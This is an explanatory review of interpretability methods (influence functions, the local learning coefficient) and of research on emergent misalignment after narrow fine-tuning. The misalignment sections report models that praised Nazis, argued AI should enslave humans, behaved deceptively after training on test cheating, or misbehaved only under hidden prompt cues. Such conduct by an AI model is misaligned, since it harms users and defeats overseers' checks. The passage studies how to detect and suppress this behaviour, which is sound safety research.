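If the losses on two texts tend to rise and fall together, more training on one should help with the other. This covariance exists at any checkpoint, even if training has not reached a minimum.

The theory predicts a peak in influence when a model switches from one solution to another. Suppose a fraction π of the sampled parameter sets is near the new solution and the rest are near the old one. The switch then adds the following to the covariance:

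π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on z) × (difference in loss on the test text)

If both losses differ by 2 between the solutions, this term is 0.19 when π is 0.05 and 1.0 when π is 0.5. The term is largest for texts on which the two solutions differ most, so researchers could use a peak to identify the data that characterises the change.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow" during the first stage, because both are animals, but hindered it when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed the same pattern. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked, which is good evidence that the method identifies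 when an example matters most.

In Pythia language models, influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. This roughly matches the known development of induction heads. Influence between opening and closing brackets was briefly helpful, then became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation more than doing so earlier.

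The causal tests cover only the toy network and a small language model. For the larger Pythia models, the evidence is that changes in influence coincide with a transition researchers already knew about. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner rather than the gradient descent that trains real networks.

### The local learning coefficient

The same theory, called singular learning theory, provides a measure of structural change that doesn't require choosing a training text or a mechanism. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly a model's parameters are constrained. It describes how the volume of nearby parameter settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller:

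volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum ∝ ε^λ (ignoring a logarithmic factor)

Consider a model with two parameters, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², changes to u and v that cancel out leave it unchanged. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's width only tenfold. A lower λ means the parameters have more freedom to vary, and the solution is simpler in that sense.

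The theory connects λ to abrupt changes through a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The learner favours the first until about 43,000 examples. By 44,000 it favours the second almost exclusively, so a gradual increase in data produces a sudden switch. *Patterning* (2026) notes that at equal loss the learner prefers the solution with the lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a switch of this kind between regions.

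Researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters around a checkpoint and averaging the rise in loss. In small transformers, the estimates change at the same points in training as known developmental stages. Barez and colleagues describe a version for single attention heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, it separated heads with different functions and helped researchers find a previously unknown circuit for common word sequences, without anyone specifying what kind of head to look for.

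According to Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, researchers had applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), but nobody had compared the results at that scale with an independently identified mechanism. Ji and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. They first used interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs, then studied all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints.

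Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the area around the trained model. They restricted their own samples to weight settings that preserved the predictions. The Bayesian influence function relies on similar sampling, so the problem may affect some of its results.

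At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit.

During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But replacing that component's effect with the typical effect across the model gave almost the same correlation (0.50), so most of the match came from a trend that all the components shared.

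A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what λ measures, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components gained influence by becoming stronger in directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count. The count could therefore miss the growth of the mechanism that someone wants to monitor.

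Redundancy is a problem here too. Removing all eight heads in the first layer together did much more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The sum of the heads' individual curvatures tracked the sum of those separate effects but not the effect of removing all eight.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

Some internal changes come before the behaviour they support. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which attention patterns for grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. In other experiments, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and rapid gains followed. Monitoring the models' internals could in principle have given advance warning of these gains.

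However, nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers knew which ability had appeared, found a related internal change and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. We therefore don't know how often similar changes occur without a new ability following, or how many false alarms a monitor would raise. Estimates of λ have the same weakness, and nobody has yet used them to predict a transition before it occurred.

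The successful forecasts so far have mostly relied on models' behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues (2024) measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to the case of no fine-tuning. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

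Jones and colleagues (2025) used a related approach for rare harmful responses. They used the highest probabilities of such a response in a small sample of queries to extrapolate the risk to as many as 1,000 times more queries. Both methods require someone to name the ability or harm in advance, so neither can be used to predict a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

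## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered what they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code, some of the models praised Nazis and argued that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had designed or predicted this behaviour, and several groups have since studied it with sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and patching, so it is a good test of whether such tools can capture emergent behaviour.

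### From insecure code to hostile answers

The dataset contained 6,000 requests for ordinary code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often, GPT-4o mini did so only when asked for code, and the effect also appeared in open models.

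Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, and those trained on only 500 different insecure examples showed little, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions, so the insecure code had done more than weaken refusals. The misalignment largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, which suggested that the implied intention mattered more than the code.

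Later work weakened that last result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational data does misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the training requests. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each dataset. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational data and 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the original.

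All these rates come from a language model that grades each answer. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially with a different judge or threshold, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

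Researchers at OpenAI looked for the change inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned it on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, then proceeded as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text.
2. Give the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts, and measure how much each latent's average activity rises after fine-tuning.
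3. Take the 1,000 latents with the largest rises. Steer the original model with each one and count the misaligned answers.
4. Steer the fine-tuned models the opposite way and check whether they improve.

This left ten latents that could cause and suppress misalignment. The strongest, called the toxic persona latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character. Several others responded to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

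Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. But a single character does not explain all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single latent matched any fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour.

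In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they read the descriptions of strongly changed latents and chose about 30, a fifth of which caused misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. For three of the models, they also tested latents picked at random from the same list. The chosen latents produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones, so the descriptions were useful for finding latents that cause misalignment.

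The size of a latent's change did not correlate with how well the latent worked for steering, although researchers use it to decide which latents to examine. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B also did not consistently suppress it across fine-tuning subjects.

### One direction for several models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a similar result without a dictionary. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they made a steering vector from a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from the activations of many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The directions found in differently fine-tuned models were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

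Such a direction can also help to locate components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They patched each of 368 attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved a later layer's activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five for all three models. The researchers then gave each model's top five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model:

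| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter, but more than half of the misalignment in the medical model remained. The ranking also came from testing one head at a time, so it could have missed heads that can compensate for one another. The test used only nine prompts.

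### A strong claim and a weaker one

These results count against the strong claim that linear tools miss emergent behaviour because it is too complicated for them. Emergent misalignment is broad, nobody trained for it, and it appeared in a model that millions of people were using. Adding or subtracting a single vector could still produce much of it or suppress it. A behaviour can therefore surprise people and still be controlled by something simple inside the model. The later layers may respond to the vector in a very non-linear way, but steering doesn't need their response to be linear.

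A weaker claim is that linear tools cannot be relied on to discover an emergent behaviour or explain where it came from. The experiments so far barely test this claim. The researchers already had prompts that brought out the misbehaviour and a grader that recognised it, and they used both to narrow 1,000 latents to ten. They could also compare two nearly identical models, and the relevant difference stood out because brief fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leaves most of a model unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case for these reasons. Researchers studying an ability that develops gradually during pretraining would have no such pair of models to compare.

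Another limitation of steering is that it shows a vector is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that training produced the behaviour by strengthening that vector.

### Warning signs before the outputs change

Some evidence suggests that latents can give early warning. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating in programming tests. That version scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

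Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that, in the 5% result, the latent may have detected misbehaviour that was already present but that the standard questions missed. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and the models seemed well behaved on the standard questions. But even with 5% insecure code, models misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings. With 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under such a prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Applying this to the 5% result is a conjecture, because the two studies used different good data. If it is correct, the latent is still as useful for monitoring, but it did not predict the misbehaviour in advance.

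Other researchers have tried to predict misbehaviour before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned the answer to each prompt will be.

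The −0.73 correlation overstates the link between distance and misalignment, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that worked best. Averaging removes most of the variation that distance does not explain, so a correlation of −0.25 across single prompts would become about −0.76 across groups of 20. Distance can predict where misalignment will spread once someone knows that the data causes it, but it can't show whether a dataset is harmful, since good and bad answers to the same training prompts would give the same distances.

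Another proposed warning sign, an abrupt turn in the newly trained weights, appears unreliable. Earlier work had reported that this turn occurred as misalignment set in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. The turn appeared only in the first phase and did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

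### Where the shared direction fails

Soligo and colleagues compared directions that came from similar kinds of data. Li and colleagues show that the similarity between directions can vanish when the format changes. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format matters even when the content stays the same. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions for medical advice written as conversation and as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

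Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can make another model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues don't explain the increase. The medical model's activations may have been on the aligned side of the other model's direction. If their projection onto that direction was −2, for example, removing the direction would change it to 0, which is a move towards misalignment. Whatever the cause, a safeguard built from one known case could make another case worse.

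The shared misalignment direction also does not reliably predict how small changes in wording affect the harmfulness of answers. Adding a random token to the end of a question often changed how harmful the answers were. The correlation between this change and the projection onto the shared direction was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. A different direction, fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores on hundreds of other prompts, did better (0.53 to 0.75), so the behaviour may still have a linear description where the shared direction fails. However, fitting this second direction required a misaligned model and a grader.

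The open models whose activations these researchers examined have at most 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. There is also less evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding bad answers, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes later work that found it in a production training pipeline and in open models. However, Wang and colleagues' evidence of a persona in o3-mini was the model's written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". They took their latent measurements from versions of GPT-4o trained on example answers.

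### How fine-tuning produces the change

Intervening during training is a more direct way to find out what the training depends on. Nadaf did this with a small subspace that existed in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. To find it, Nadaf gave the model the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and compared the activations. The subspaces found for four unrelated topics largely overlapped.

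| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of equal dimension throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Remove the subspace only after fine-tuning | About 36% fewer than without removal |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% |

This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already represent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining that could still steer the finished model. But removing the subspace during training also stopped Nadaf's model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to give it at all, not only from generalising. Removing the subspace after training had a much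 smaller effect. This suggests that what a model needs to learn a behaviour can differ from what it needs to produce it later, though removal after training may simply be a weaker intervention.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead tried to keep the narrow lesson and block its spread. They selected 20 latents in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B by steering, then penalised fine-tuning for pushing them in the misaligned direction:

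total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · Σ_k (harmful change in latent k)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the change is relative to the original model. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the models still learned to give the intended bad advice almost as well. But the misalignment gradually returned with several more passes through the data, even when all the later layers were frozen. Replacing the whole layer-20 activation with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was still in that layer but no longer depended on the 20 latents. A new search found other latents there that could steer the behaviour. As with backup heads, finding one set of components that controls a behaviour does not rule out another set that could take over.

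A latent's meaning also does not fully predict which data will cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful latents and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change behaviour. The text's form or machine-written phrasing therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

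### Searching without a known behaviour

As a step towards detecting behaviour that nobody has noticed, Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100 of 2.1 million, few enough for a person to read every description. But someone would have to recognise which descriptions mattered. In the open models, most of the 200 latents with the largest changes in each direction had no obvious link to alignment and concerned things such as conversation structure. Testing whether a suspicious latent has any effect also requires prompts that bring out the behaviour.

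A crosscoder is designed for this kind of search. It learns one dictionary for two models at once, so researchers can look for latents that matter in only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing versions work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model. Its version gives extra weight to whatever differs between the two models. It found latents responsible for the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched simpler methods that don't use a dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to pairs of models with different architectures and recommends them as a first step in looking for unknown behaviours, to be followed by other tests. The ten models tested in *Delta-Crosscoder*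 had known behaviours, such as believing invented facts or playing a word-guessing game, so the results don't show how often the method would miss a fault that wasn't deliberately trained in.
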